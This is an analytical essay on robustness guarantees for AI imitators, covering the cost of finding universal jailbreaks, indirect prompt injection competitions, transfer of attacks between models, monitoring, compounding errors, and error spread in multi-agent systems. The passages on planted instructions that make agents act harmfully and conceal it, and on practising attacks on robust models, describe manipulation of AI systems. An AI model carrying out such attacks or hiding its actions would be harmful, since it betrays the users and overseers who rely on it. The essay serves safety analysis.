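Other testers measure the time or money needed to find a universal jailbreak, an input technique that gets past a model's safeguards on a wide range of harmful requests. By the time it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found one for every system it had tested. For requests about biological misuse, its experts needed 10 minutes with one system and more than seven hours with another released six months later. In 2026, the same team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot, according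 to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) estimates the dollar cost of finding a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Finding one for Grok 4.5 cost about $58. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that an attacker using its tools would have to spend more than $14,000. It describes its results as a floor and not a certificate of safety.

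The number of jailbreaks an attacker finds depends on skill as well as the number of attempts. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each model. On Grok 4.5, the random attacks yielded 63 universal jailbreaks and the expert-guided ones yielded 385. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the numbers were 18 and 231. A guarantee that holds against a thousand attempts by an unskilled searcher may therefore fail against a hundred by an expert.

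It also matters whether the failures are separate. The technical report *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) points out that hundreds of jailbreaks may be minor variants of a single one, and that finding the first of these is harder than finding one of hundreds that are widely scattered. Dividing total spending by the number of jailbreaks would then underestimate the cost of the first success.

In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) propose measuring effort by the computation an attack uses, because this can differ by orders of magnitude between two attacks with the same number of queries. They plot the risk of a successful attack against the attacker's computing budget. Such a curve expresses a limited-search guarantee well because it gives the risk at every budget, but it covers only attacks the testers thought to try.

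### What a failed search shows

In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini argues that adversarial testing is useful even for people who aren't worried about attackers. He says that if an adversary can't make a system fail, randomness alone won't either, because the adversary would have found any failure that randomness could cause.

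This is a good argument when the adversary's search is wide enough. On the spheres, a search found errors that 20 million random points had missed. But people testing a language model may try hundreds of thousands of prompts, while its users send billions of queries a day, including kinds of requests that no tester imagined. Jones and colleagues note that a search can miss a behaviour by looking at the wrong kind of input. It can also find failures that are too rare to come up in practice.

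Carlini also doubts that anyone can tell how good a search for attacks on a language model is. If someone gave him a defence for an image classifier, he could say within two days whether it worked, because an attacker only has to follow the gradient that raises the loss. Text changes in discrete steps, so this method doesn't carry over directly, and no formula can determine whether a reply explains how to build a bomb. Language models may be easier to defend because there are far fewer possible texts than possible images, but Carlini said he would not know whether a defence had succeeded.

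OpenAI has since used over 700,000 GPU hours in an automated search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, equivalent to running one chip for about 80 years. This makes an attacker with a small budget less likely to find a jailbreak by the same methods, but it is much weaker evidence about attackers who use different methods.

### Environments that change

The environment can become very different from the recording even when nobody is trying to make the imitator fail. For example, the company buys new accounting software, or the government redesigns a tax form, and the recording may contain nothing similar. A screen from software released last week had almost no chance of appearing in the recording, so the shift can amount to a hundred bits or more. The bound 2ᵏe then provides no protection.

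To deal with this, the company needs a new estimate of the average failure rate, but not a worst-case guarantee. Suppose 5 per cent of the screens now come from the new software, and the imitator leaves the human range on one in a thousand of those screens. The overall failure rate is then about 5 × 10⁻⁵, or 50,000 times the old rate of 10⁻⁹. Since nothing steers the imitator towards the failures or hides them from a random sample, someone who checks a few thousand of the new screens will probably find some. The company would have to repeat the check after later changes. Jones and colleagues note that data from an early trial can make a test more realistic, but can't account for changes over time.

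The imitator itself causes some changes in its inputs. Suppose many companies use the imitator, and a supplier notices that it pays invoices a week early when the subject line contains a certain phrase. The supplier starts using the phrase on every invoice, and other suppliers copy it. None of them wants to break anything, and they don't know that the human worker would have ignored the phrase. But the phrase spreads because of its effect on the imitator, so these invoices are chosen inputs.

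Each time the phrase's share of the mail doubles, the suppliers apply another bit of selection. If the phrase starts on one invoice in a million and doubles every month, it will be on about one in a thousand after ten months and nearly all after twenty. A bounded-selection guarantee fits this case well because the company can measure how quickly the bits accumulate. It can compare each month's mail with the recording and ask a person how they would have responded to the phrases that have spread fastest. A guarantee that holds up to ten bits gives the company ten months to notice this phrase.

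### Text that someone has planted

The environment becomes adversarial when someone can put text in it that is aimed at the imitator. An AI agent that reads email, documents and web pages takes in text written by strangers, and some of it may contain instructions meant for the agent. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Whoever writes the instructions may be a person or another AI agent, and doesn't need an account with the developer, only a place to put text that the agent will read.

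*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a public competition with about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. Planted text had an average success rate of 27.1 per cent, compared with 5.7 per cent for direct attacks by users. When the researchers ran a selected set of attacks, most models failed on nearly every type of forbidden behaviour within ten queries.

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a later competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, the planted text had to make the agent take a harmful action and leave any sign of it out of its final reply to the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For agents that operate a computer through screenshots, as the office-worker imitator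 does, the average success rate was 3.13 per cent.

Successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so participants showed no sign of running out of ways to succeed. Even Claude Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how often such single-turn attacks would succeed, because participants could see the agent's whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Real attackers usually know less. But the rates average over all participants, including beginners, so a skilled attacker with the same information would probably do better.

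OpenAI's internal tests suggest that developers can reduce these rates considerably. Resistance to planted text rose from 96.23 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, so the failure rate fell by a factor of about 18. OpenAI used an automated attacker, GPT-Red, both in training Astra and in this test, so the improvement may be smaller against other attackers. An attacker can also offset the improvement by planting about 18 times as many texts, if the attempts are independent.

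Nearly everything the office-worker imitator reads comes from outside the company, so planted text is a bigger problem for it than hostile users are. If it fails on planted text as often as Astra does, 0.21 per cent of the time, a thief who sends a hundred different messages has about a 19 per cent chance that at least one works. These competitions and tests measure how often agents fail, but the human-level ceiling concerns only how often they fail where a person wouldn't.

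### One message for every copy

A trick that fools one accountant may not fool the next, who has different memories and habits and may have heard about it. Copies of an imitator have the same parameters, so they all respond to a given input with the same probabilities. Suppose a forged letter fools one accountant in a thousand. If a con artist sends it to a million companies, he steals from about a thousand of them and alerts many others. If those companies used copies of the imitator instead, a message that makes it pay half the time would let him steal from about half a million.

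However, the thief's message is only part of the input. The imitator also conditions on the screen, earlier mail and its own recent actions, which differ between companies. A message that works on the thief's copy may therefore fail elsewhere, so he needs one that works in many settings.

Dziemian and colleagues found that such messages exist. One group of 63 nearly identical successful attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The researchers also reran successful attacks on the models they had worked on before. Many failed the second time, but at least half of those against the Claude and GPT models worked again.

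Attacks also transferred between models with different parameters, just as some altered pictures fool several networks. They transferred mostly from more robust models to less robust ones. Attacks that had fooled Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44 and 81 per cent of the time, while none that had fooled Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A thief without a copy of the imitator should therefore practise on a robust system.

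Shared parameters also help the defender. Once the vendor of the imitator learns about a trick, it can update every copy that it hosts, whereas human accountants each have to hear about it. How much a thief gains from a message therefore depends on how many copies the message reaches before the vendor notices.

### Limits on the searcher's effort

Developers can limit who may use a system, how many requests each user may send, and how long suspicious behaviour goes unnoticed. OpenAI reserves the most sensitive biological and cybersecurity capabilities of its GPT-5.6 models for trusted defenders. According to its account of preparing Astra for release, it also protects against cyber abuse by using classifiers that check for misuse as the system runs, and by detecting and disrupting threats later. If such limits hold, the system has to be safe only on the inputs that someone can find within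 the effort the limits allow.

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failed attempt leads the developer to notice and block the attacker with probability d. The chance that the attacker succeeds before the developer blocks him is

p / (p + (1 − p)d).

If each attempt has a 0.21 per cent chance of success and nobody is monitoring, an attacker who keeps trying is certain to succeed eventually. If the developer notices 1 per cent of failed attempts, his chance of succeeding before he is noticed falls to about 17 per cent. If it notices 10 per cent, his chance is about 2 per cent. An attacker who can return under 40 different names still has a better than even chance at that 10 per cent rate, so monitoring works much better when identities are hard to fake. Rate limits don't change these probabilities, but they give the developer more time to examine the logs between attempts.

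A high price can also stop an attacker who only wants money. Ehghaghi and colleagues want to measure computing costs partly so that people can judge whether an attack is worth its cost to the attacker. That depends heavily on the number of copies. If finding a working message costs $14,000 and each company loses $10,000, the thief makes a profit at the second company. The search is unprofitable only if it costs more than he can steal from all the copies he reaches before the vendor reacts. A high price may not deter someone who wants to cause damage rather than make money.

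The industry is beginning to assess jailbreaks in a similar way. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes a draft rating system from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The system scores how easy a jailbreak is to discover and use, and how much it lets an attacker do. A serious failure that nobody is likely to find therefore gets a lower rating than one that anyone could find by accident.

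Limits on access stop working once an attacker has the model's parameters, because he can then search on his own computer, with no rate limit and no one seeing his failed attempts. AISI adds that developers can't patch models whose parameters are public, because they no longer host them. In *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), the leader of AISI's red team reports that such models are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Better automated search can also make a limit inadequate, since a task that took an expert seven hours may later take a program a few minutes.

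For the office-worker imitator, the vendor could keep the parameters on its own servers and check which companies it serves. A bank could hold the first payment to any new account for a day, so the thief would have to wait that long to find out whether a message had worked. Meanwhile, the vendor could compare payments across companies and freeze them if several companies paid the same new account on the same morning. With these measures, the imitator would need to be safe only against messages that a stranger could find in a small number of slow, visible attempts.

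That is a much weaker requirement than safety on every possible input, but it depends on the vendor keeping the parameters secret. If someone steals them, the imitator has to be safe on any input the thief's computer can find. The limits also don't prevent failures on ordinary mail, which can happen without anyone searching for them. The imitator would still need an average-case guarantee strict enough for the billion inputs that its million copies receive each day.

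## Inputs from other agents and from the imitator's own earlier outputs

An imitator supplies some of its own inputs. When the office-worker imitator misfiles an invoice, the next screen shows the misfiled invoice, and its record of recent actions now includes a mistake the worker might never have made. The recording of her work shows how she handles situations she gets into, but it may not show how she would recover from one that only the imitator gets into. One small error can therefore lead to an unfamiliar input, which makes another error more likely.

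### How errors add up over a long run

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, calculated how bad this can get. Suppose a run has T steps and the demonstrator always takes the same action in a given situation. Suppose also that, in the situations the demonstrator's actions lead to, the imitator takes a different action with an average probability of e per step.

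Until its first error, the imitator has done exactly what the demonstrator would have done, so it is still in familiar situations. The chance that its first error comes at step t is therefore at most eₜ, its error rate at that step. At worst, it never finds its way back and gets all the remaining T − t + 1 steps wrong. The expected number of wrong steps is then at most

Σ eₜ (T − t + 1) ≤ T × Σ eₜ = T²e.

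If someone put the imitator back on track after every error, the expected number would be only Te.

An imitator with a one in 10,000 chance of error on each action gets an average of 0.1 actions wrong in a run of 1,000 if someone corrects each error. If it never recovers from its first error, the average is about 48. About nine runs in ten contain no error in either case, but in the rest, an imitator that never recovers gets about half its actions wrong on average.

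Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Matti Kääriäinen in which the expected number of mistakes is

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2e)^(T+1)) / (4e) + 1/2.

The same formula describes a bookkeeping imitator that must alternate entries between two columns and checks its last entry to see which column comes next. One slip puts every later entry in the wrong column until another slip reverses the error. With the same numbers, about 47 of the 1,000 entries are wrong.

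At an error rate of 10⁻⁹ per action, this drift is rare but can still do harm. Over a day of 10,000 actions, each copy has a one in 100,000 chance of going wrong. Among a million copies, about ten would go wrong each day, and if none recovered, they would take about 50,000 wrong actions by the end of that day.

Drift can happen without an adversary choosing the inputs, because they arise from the world's responses to what the imitator does. An average-case guarantee over the demonstrator's situations limits how often drift begins to at most Te per run, but it doesn't limit what happens afterwards. To limit that too, the company needs an average-case guarantee over the inputs that the imitator's own actions lead to, which a recording of the worker alone can't establish.

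### Corrections on the imitator's own inputs

Ross and colleagues proposed a method called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) to get the missing data. Developers train an imitator on the demonstrator's recording. They let it act, note the situations it reaches, and ask the demonstrator what to do in each one. They then add these answers to the recording, train a new imitator on everything collected so far, and repeat. In tests on a racing game and *Super Mario Bros.*, DAgger worked better than earlier methods.

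The benefit depends on how much loss an error causes if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. Call the largest such loss u. Ross and colleagues show that if the imitator's error rate on its own inputs is e, the total extra loss over T actions is at most uTe. If the worker could repair any mistake within five actions, a run of 1,000 actions with an error rate of one in 10,000 would lose at most half an action on average. The bound for DAgger adds a constant term and requires a number of training rounds that grows roughly in proportion to uT.

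Some office mistakes can't be repaired. If the imitator has sent the company's balance to a stranger, the worker can't get the money back in five actions, and u is as large as the loss. DAgger also requires the imitator to reach bad situations so that the worker can say what she would do in them. The company would therefore have to let it make mistakes in a simulated office first.

A safety device can also take an imitator to unfamiliar inputs. In *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning*, Geiger and Straehle (2022) studied driver imitators whose final layer replaces unsafe actions with safe ones. If developers add the layer only after training, the car can reach situations it never learned to recover from, and the imitation error can grow with the square of the run's length. If they also train with the layer, the error grows only in proportion to the length.

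### Whole runs instead of single steps

The T² bound starts from the error rate on single steps. Foster and colleagues obtained a better result by comparing whole runs. They used the squared Hellinger distance,

D = Σ (√P(run) − √Q(run))²,

where P and Q are the probabilities that the demonstrator and the imitator give to each complete run. D is 0 if the two behave identically and 2 if they never produce the same run. For a demonstrator who does one definite thing in each situation, the imitator's expected shortfall is at most 4RD, where R is the most that a whole run can be worth. The length of the run doesn't appear.

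The proof relies on a symmetry between the demonstrator and the imitator. The chance that they disagree at least once is the same whether we follow the demonstrator and check if the imitator would have differed, or follow the imitator and check if the demonstrator would have. This is because the two are on the same path until they first disagree.

Training with log loss keeps D small. If the training program can choose among M policies and has n recorded runs, then with probability at least 1 − δ the shortfall is at most

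8R ln(2M/δ) / n.

In a toy case with a million policies, 10,000 recorded runs and δ = 1 per cent, the bound is about 1.5 per cent of R, whether a run has a hundred actions or a hundred thousand. A neural network can represent far more than a million policies. If each of the T steps can cost a pound, R is T pounds, so the bound grows in proportion to T instead of T².

Foster and colleagues tested this with a simulated walking figure and the Atari game *Beamrider*, and found that the imitators did no worse on longer runs. But when the task was to close a string of brackets in the right order, the imitators did worse on longer strings. The researchers attribute this to longer strings requiring a more complex policy, so the training program has to choose from a larger set of policies.

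The result weakens the claim that imitators must drift, but the office worker doesn't meet its conditions because people don't always do the same thing in the same situation. Foster and colleagues show that when demonstrators are unpredictable and each step can add to the total loss, learning may still require a number of recorded runs that grows with T². Collecting corrections during training doesn't remove this requirement in general. The number grows only in proportion to T if no single action changes the expected outcome by much.

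The result also requires that one of the available policies match the demonstrator exactly. The office imitator can't hear the worker's phone calls, so perhaps no policy that sees only her screen behaves as she does. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. Over 1,000 steps, training on next-step prediction may select a policy with a D of around 0.1 even if the best available policy has a D of 10⁻⁴. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that this kind of growth can occur with every training objective that adds up losses step by step. Another method avoids it in principle but takes too much computation to be practical.

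Even when all the conditions hold, these bounds apply only to the average over runs that start in the usual way, so they guarantee nothing if a thief writes the first message.

### Mistakes as evidence about the author

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models make more errors after seeing their own earlier errors. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models almost always got the first turn right, but even the best in this part of the study, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns more than half the time.

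To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with a history containing a chosen proportion of errors. The more errors it contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect after a history without errors but still did worse after one with errors. Models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

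Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning trains a model to succeed at the task rather than to produce the most likely continuation. Another possible reason is that these models no longer see their earlier reasoning. The first explanation would count against pure imitators, because they are trained only to produce likely continuations.

Such behaviour can even be correct prediction. Suppose an imitator learned from many clerks, of whom nine in ten are careful and get 1 per cent of entries wrong, while the rest get 20 per cent wrong. At first it should get about 3 per cent of entries wrong. If two of its first five entries are wrong, there is about a 96 per cent probability that a record like this came from a careless clerk, so an ideal predictor would get about 19 per cent of the following entries wrong. The imitator stays within the human range, but its chance early errors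 have led it to imitate a careless clerk. An average-case guarantee relative to the demonstrators therefore does not rule out this kind of decline. An imitator trained on one careful person should decline less.

Information that a system carries from step to step seems especially fragile. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), a model wrote down a counter and read it back at every step. Inserting blocks of text into the model's context damaged the counter much more than it damaged the work within each step.

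### Errors that pass between agents

Suppose the company's suppliers replace their clerks with AI agents. The agents' emails may look quite unlike human ones, even though none of the agents is trying to change how the imitator behaves. Considered individually, each agent faces a changed environment, so the company needs a new average-case estimate. The imitator's errors can also carry over into the work of agents that read its output, so it matters how often an agent that receives an error corrects it.

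Suppose ten agents work in a chain, and each one introduces an error into correct work 1 per cent of the time. If each agent passes on 90 per cent of the errors it receives, the final output is wrong about 6 per cent of the time. If each passes on only half, the final output is wrong about 2 per cent of the time. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) develops a much more general model of this kind, which uses measurements of how single agents respond to errors to make a prediction for the whole group. The model identified which groups were relatively prone to spreading errors.

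Some groups of agents correct very few errors. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) describes an experiment on six frameworks for running teams of language-model agents, in which researchers put one false statement in the first agent's instructions and counted how many agents adopted it. In five of the six frameworks, every agent eventually did, even in some teams that included a reviewer. This is a severe test because agents have good reason to trust their instructions. A mistake in a colleague's email might spread less easily.

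Studies of errors that arose on their own also suggest that agents often miss chances to correct them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traces 95 failed runs to their origins. Typically, an agent formed a false belief and sent it to another agent, which acted on it. The median distance from the origin to the visible failure was five recorded hops. In one of the systems, 90 per cent of the failed runs contained evidence against the error, but no agent had used it. The study includes only failures, so it doesn't show how often agents catch errors. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites another study of a team with a planner, an executor and a critic. Later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors, and a flawed plan at the first step was the best predictor of failure.

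People also pass on false rumours, so an imitator that believes a colleague's mistake may still be within the human range. But the ceiling argument requires the whole group of imitators to be no worse than a group of people, and a guarantee about how each imitator handles ordinary office mail doesn't establish that.

### Agents with opposed aims

An agent may also gain from making the imitator behave differently. Suppose a supplier's agent tries 1,000 ordinary wordings of a payment request and keeps the one that gets the money soonest. That is at most ten bits of selection. If it then tries 1,000 variations on the winner, and 1,000 on the winner of those, it may reach thirty bits, at which point an average failure rate of 10⁻⁹ guarantees nothing. The agent can do this much faster than human suppliers can by copying each other's wording.

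Against such an agent, the imitator needs a limited-search guarantee, as it does against people who plant text for it to read. Designers can do better in some physical settings. Geiger and Straehle count a driving action as safe only if the car could still avoid a collision afterwards, whatever the other drivers did. Their system checks this by considering fallback manoeuvres such as emergency braking. The guarantee is worst-case over the other drivers' behaviour, provided the system's model of how cars move is right. An office could similarly allow only payments that the bank can reverse, but nobody has an equally clear test for whether an email is safe to send.

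An instruction can also persist after the agent that first sent it is gone. *Mind Viruses* (2026) tested whether an agent would get others to adopt an idea and pass it on if the idea was written into a file that held the agent's goals. A language model judged a new agent infected only if the agent's files both reflected the idea and told the agent to keep spreading it. In one example, the infection rate at the third hop along a chain was about 16 per cent. At that rate, an idea will keep spreading if every infected agent contacts at least seven new ones. So even if an imitator rejects a harmful instruction five times out of six, the instruction may still spread through a large, well-connected group.

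### Copies that agree with each other

A copy of the imitator is often a poor check on its work. Suppose an independent reviewer misses 10 per cent of the imitator's errors. A copy that shares the blind spots behind half of the errors, and misses 10 per cent of the rest, would miss 55 per cent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that agents built on the same model share blind spots and biases, which makes them worse at correcting each other.

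This can happen without the copies coordinating. A copy that reads another's conclusion may accept it because it would have written the same thing. The worker's recording also doesn't show how she behaves when every colleague thinks exactly as she does. She has probably relied on someone in the office noticing what she overlooks.

The company therefore needs to know how often the copies fail together, in addition to having a guarantee for each copy. It can measure this on natural inputs by giving several copies the same cases, though the result would not cover cases an adversary chose.

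### Amplification and its security

In some safety proposals, copies of an imitator consult each other. In Christiano's amplification, a person with a hard question divides it into easier ones and gives these to copies of an AI assistant that has learned to imitate her. The copies may divide their questions further. Developers then train a new assistant to imitate the whole team of person and copies, and the person uses copies of this better assistant in the next round. The aim is to increase capability each round while always imitating people or teams that people direct.

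If each question leads to ten others, through four levels, the team answers 11,111 questions in all. If each copy fails once in 10,000 questions and any failure spoils the final answer, the team fails about 67 per cent of the time.

Christiano treated failures due to chance separately from failures due to bad inputs. Having several copies answer the same question and vote makes chance failures rarer. If three copies each fail independently once in 10,000 questions, a majority fails about three times in a hundred million. Voting works for Imitator A but not for Imitator B, because B's copies all fail together.

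Christiano proposed "security amplification" to make bad inputs much harder to find. One copy receives a fragment or short description of an outside input and asks other copies about the rest, so no copy reads the whole input. The thief's corrupted file might then never reach any copy in the form that triggers the failure.

If each fragment carries only 20 bits, there are about a million possible fragments, and developers could test all of them. This would give a worst-case guarantee for a single copy's response to a single fragment. But the office worker may recognise a fraud from the tone of a whole letter, which no 20-bit fragment conveys. A misleading argument might also still mislead after being cut into pieces if each step looks reasonable by itself.

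Amplification needs every copy to be robust against questions and answers from other copies, some of which may already have failed. In security amplification, the copies must also withstand fragments that an outside attacker has arranged. The later training step can add weaknesses too, because a new assistant can imitate a secure team well on average and still fail on inputs that the team handled. Christiano hoped for systems as secure as the learning algorithm itself, so his method can remove weaknesses inherited from the first assistant but not those that training keeps creating.

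### An adviser slightly smarter than the person

Cole Wyeth, an AI safety researcher, considers this kind of amplification highly unstable. In 2025 he proposed an alternative, Adversarially Robust Augmentation and Distillation, with ideas from another researcher, Abram Demski. In it, a person consults a separately trained AI adviser that is only slightly smarter than they are. The person follows a protocol meant to ensure the advice they use doesn't harm them in expectation. Developers record what the person and adviser do together, train an imitator on it, and give that imitator a slightly smarter adviser of its own.

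Wyeth illustrates the protocol with a bet. You can take $6 or let a computer pick one of ten coded numbers at random and pay you $10 if a certain digit of the decoded number is 1. You can't decode the numbers, but the adviser can. If it decodes seven that would pay, the bet is worth at least $7 on average, so you should take the bet. If it shows you only five, it may be hiding five that would not pay, so you should take the $6.

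Suppose you know that the other five are in a code that the adviser can't break. The adviser can't have chosen which of those to hide, so you can treat each as having an even chance of paying. The bet is worth 0.5 × $10 + 0.5 × 0.5 × $10 = $7.50, and you should accept. The adviser has the same motives in both cases, but in the second it lacks the computing power to select against you.

In the strictest version, the adviser may only supply a proof that the person has asked for, or fail to supply one. A program checks the proof and the person never reads it, so the adviser's only freedom is to withhold proofs. With m questions fixed in advance, there are 2ᵐ patterns of success and failure, so choosing among them applies at most m bits of selection, compared with picking a pattern at random. If the person (or the imitator that replaces them) makes a catastrophic mistake on only one in a billion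 patterns, the bound still guarantees nothing once there are thirty questions. Wyeth eventually wants to allow richer advice, which would give the adviser more room to select.

The plan therefore requires the person, and each imitator that takes over from them, to be robust against a possibly hostile adviser. Because the plan limits what the adviser can do, they don't need to be robust against every possible input. Wyeth later doubted that those limits would hold for a language model, because training can do an enormous amount of computation in advance and store the results. The person in the bet might then be wrong about which codes the adviser can break. Even before he had this doubt, Wyeth put the chance of catastrophic failure at around 25 per cent if people did everything right.

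Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, worried that the successive advisers might share a harmful goal and all try to manipulate the person. Wyeth thought this very unlikely because the advisers would come from separate training runs. Separate training gives some protection, but separately trained networks often make the same errors on altered pictures, so assuming that the advisers' goals are independent would be risky.

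Byrnes's main objection is that imitation can capture what a person knows at one time, but not how a person works out new things over weeks and months. If so, an imitator would be much less capable than the person it replaces. If developers add another method so the system keeps learning, it is no longer a pure imitator, and Cohen and Hutter's argument no longer covers it. He imagines a *Pac-Man* player that learns from people who are kind to the ghosts. If it then keeps learning by maximizing its score, it will soon stop being kind.

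Wyeth replied that people learn, so a good enough imitation of a person would also learn, and in the same way. Byrnes answered with a test based on AlphaZero, a program that learns chess by playing against itself. Suppose we train AlphaZero to grandmaster level, a rating of 2500, and then train another network on the record of how it improved. Could that network continue the improvement to 3500 with no further changes to its parameters? Byrnes was sure it could not. Wyeth agreed about present systems but thought a future imitator could do it with a similar amount of practice.

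Wyeth also argued that someone will work out how to make AI generalize to unfamiliar situations before any AI is dangerous, since a dangerous AI must be able to generalize. Byrnes replied that other kinds of AI might learn to generalize while imitators never do. This seems right, so the arrival of dangerous AI would not show that imitators had become reliable.

Byrnes and Wyeth disagree partly about drift. An imitator that works and learns for a year takes about 2.5 million actions. Even if it leaves the human range only once in a billion actions on inputs like those in its recording, it has up to a 0.25 per cent chance of doing so during the year. It will also come to know things the worker didn't know when the company recorded her, so its inputs will move away from the recording even if it makes no mistakes. If Byrnes is right, the imitator will mostly fail to learn, which limits its usefulness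 more than its safety. If Wyeth is right, it can learn, and the plan then depends on whether it still responds as she would after months of experience that no recording contains.

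## Search and further training built around the imitator

The people who run an imitator can put as much pressure on it as a thief does, even if they mean no harm. Suppose the company wants its office-worker imitator to get larger discounts from suppliers. The staff might try different prompts, generate several drafts of each email and send the best one, or train the imitator further by rewarding it for the money it saves. All these methods favour outputs that score well. An output may score well because it is very good human work, or because it is something no human would have written.

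The balance between the two depends on the target. Let e be the probability that one of the imitator's outputs falls outside the human range, and r the probability that an output reaches the target. If the company keeps only outputs that reach the target, the share of them outside the human range is at most e/r. If e is 10⁻⁹ and one email in a hundred would get the discount, at most one in ten million of the successful emails is outside the human range. If only one email in a billion would get the discount, the bound is 1, so all the successful emails could be outside the human range. If no email the worker might write could get the discount, every email that does get it is outside the human range.

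An operator who asks for more than a human could produce is therefore selecting inhuman behaviour, whether or not they mean to. The resulting email may be harmless, but the human-level ceiling is no reason to expect that.

### Prompts that describe better work

Changing the prompt is the least invasive way to get better work from an imitator. *Conditioning Predictive Models* treats a language model as a predictor of what a set of "cameras" would show, where a camera is the whole process that turned events in the world into training text. On this view, a prompt is evidence rather than an instruction. The model has to infer what could have produced the prompt, because it predicts how the text would probably have continued if the prompt had appeared in the data.

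For example, if a prompt reports that Evan Hubinger, the paper's lead author, has left the San Francisco Bay Area, a model with little information about him may infer that he is going home to his family. A model with better information would take into account that he grew up in the Bay Area, and might infer that there has been an earthquake.

An operator can ask for a result without describing how to get it. The prompt can describe a researcher starting a project and then ask for an observation from a year later, which the model can predict only by predicting the work in between. Hubinger and his co-authors consider careful conditioning the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman capabilities from such models. By "slightly superhuman" they mean better than people at individual tasks, and they would still apply only that label to a system that could repeatedly simulate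 worlds containing many such intelligences for long periods.

Conditioning has limits, though. A prompt can specify that a camera shows a diamond in a vault, but not that the diamond is there, since a thief may have put a screen in front of the camera. Similarly, the company can prompt for an email that a supplier answered with a discount, but not for an honest one. Conditioning also can't draw out anything that had no way of entering the training data.

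A more serious problem is that as the requested work gets better, its most likely author changes from a human to an AI. Suppose one document in a thousand comes from an AI. If one in a hundred human documents and half of AI documents reach the requested quality, a prompt that implies this quality leaves about a 5 per cent chance that the author is an AI. For a higher quality, which one in a million human documents and one in ten AI documents reach, the chance is 99 per cent. An accurate predictor would then write what it predicts an AI would write, and that AI may be malign. Hubinger and his co-authors describe this as potentially fatal, partly because the operator may not notice.

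In this example, about one document in 10,000 is of the higher quality, so a prompt that picks out those documents applies about 13.3 bits of selection. With an average failure rate of 10⁻⁹, the imitator would fail on at most one in 100,000 of them. But that figure is misleading if failure means departing from whoever wrote the training text, because AIs wrote some of it and correctly predicting an AI wouldn't count as a failure. The ceiling argument needs a guarantee relative to humans, so the demonstrations have to come from humans. A recording of one office worker meets that condition, but a large collection of recent web pages probably doesn't.

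The count of 13.3 bits also holds only if the operator picks from ordinary prompts. If the company uses a program that keeps rewriting a prompt to raise a score, the program may arrive at a string that nobody would type. In that case the company has carried out the thief's search itself, and the average-case guarantee no longer helps.

### Keeping the best of many outputs

The company can also leave the input alone, generate n outputs and keep the one with the highest score. An output can be kept only if it is among the n, so its chance of being kept is at most n times its chance of appearing in a single draw. This amounts to at most log₂(n) bits of selection, and the failure rate is at most n × e. Keeping the best of 16 drafts applies at most four bits of selection and raises a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ to at most 1.6 × 10⁻⁸.

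Selecting outputs removes the main difference between Imitators A and B. Nobody gains by choosing A's inputs, but a billion outputs from A on a single ordinary input will probably include an inhuman one, and the company will use it if it scores highest. When the company chooses from n outputs, even the worst-case guarantee weakens by a factor of n.

How much damage this does depends on the scorer. In the 2023 discussion about planners, one participant considered an agent that generates plausible plans with one part and rates them with another. The generator might protect the agent from its bad ratings by seldom proposing plans that the rater overrates, but the participant didn't see how the generator would avoid those plans. The discussion also covered a program that generates 10,000 images and keeps the one a flawed scorer rates highest, a simpler case with at most 13.3 bits of selection.

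How well the generator protects against the flaw depends on how often it produces images that the scorer overrates. Suppose these are images with a strange pattern of pixels that the generator produces once in a trillion tries. The chance that any of the 10,000 images has the pattern is then one in a hundred million. The generator therefore gives very good protection here, whereas a search that adjusted the pixels directly would find the pattern easily. Suppose instead that the scorer overrates any picture with a caption that praises it, and that one generated image in a thousand has such a caption. About ten of the 10,000 images will have one, and one of those will almost certainly get the highest score.

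So a generator protects against flaws that it triggers much less than once in n outputs. This protection weakens as n increases, and someone who generated several trillion images would probably find the strange pattern.

Small choices also add up over a long task. If the imitator generates four candidates for every action and a scorer picks one, each choice applies two bits of selection. After fifteen actions, the program may have made a particular sequence 2³⁰ (about 10⁹) times as likely as it would be from the imitator alone, so an average failure rate of 10⁻⁹ no longer limits what the whole sequence does.

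### Choosing at random from the best

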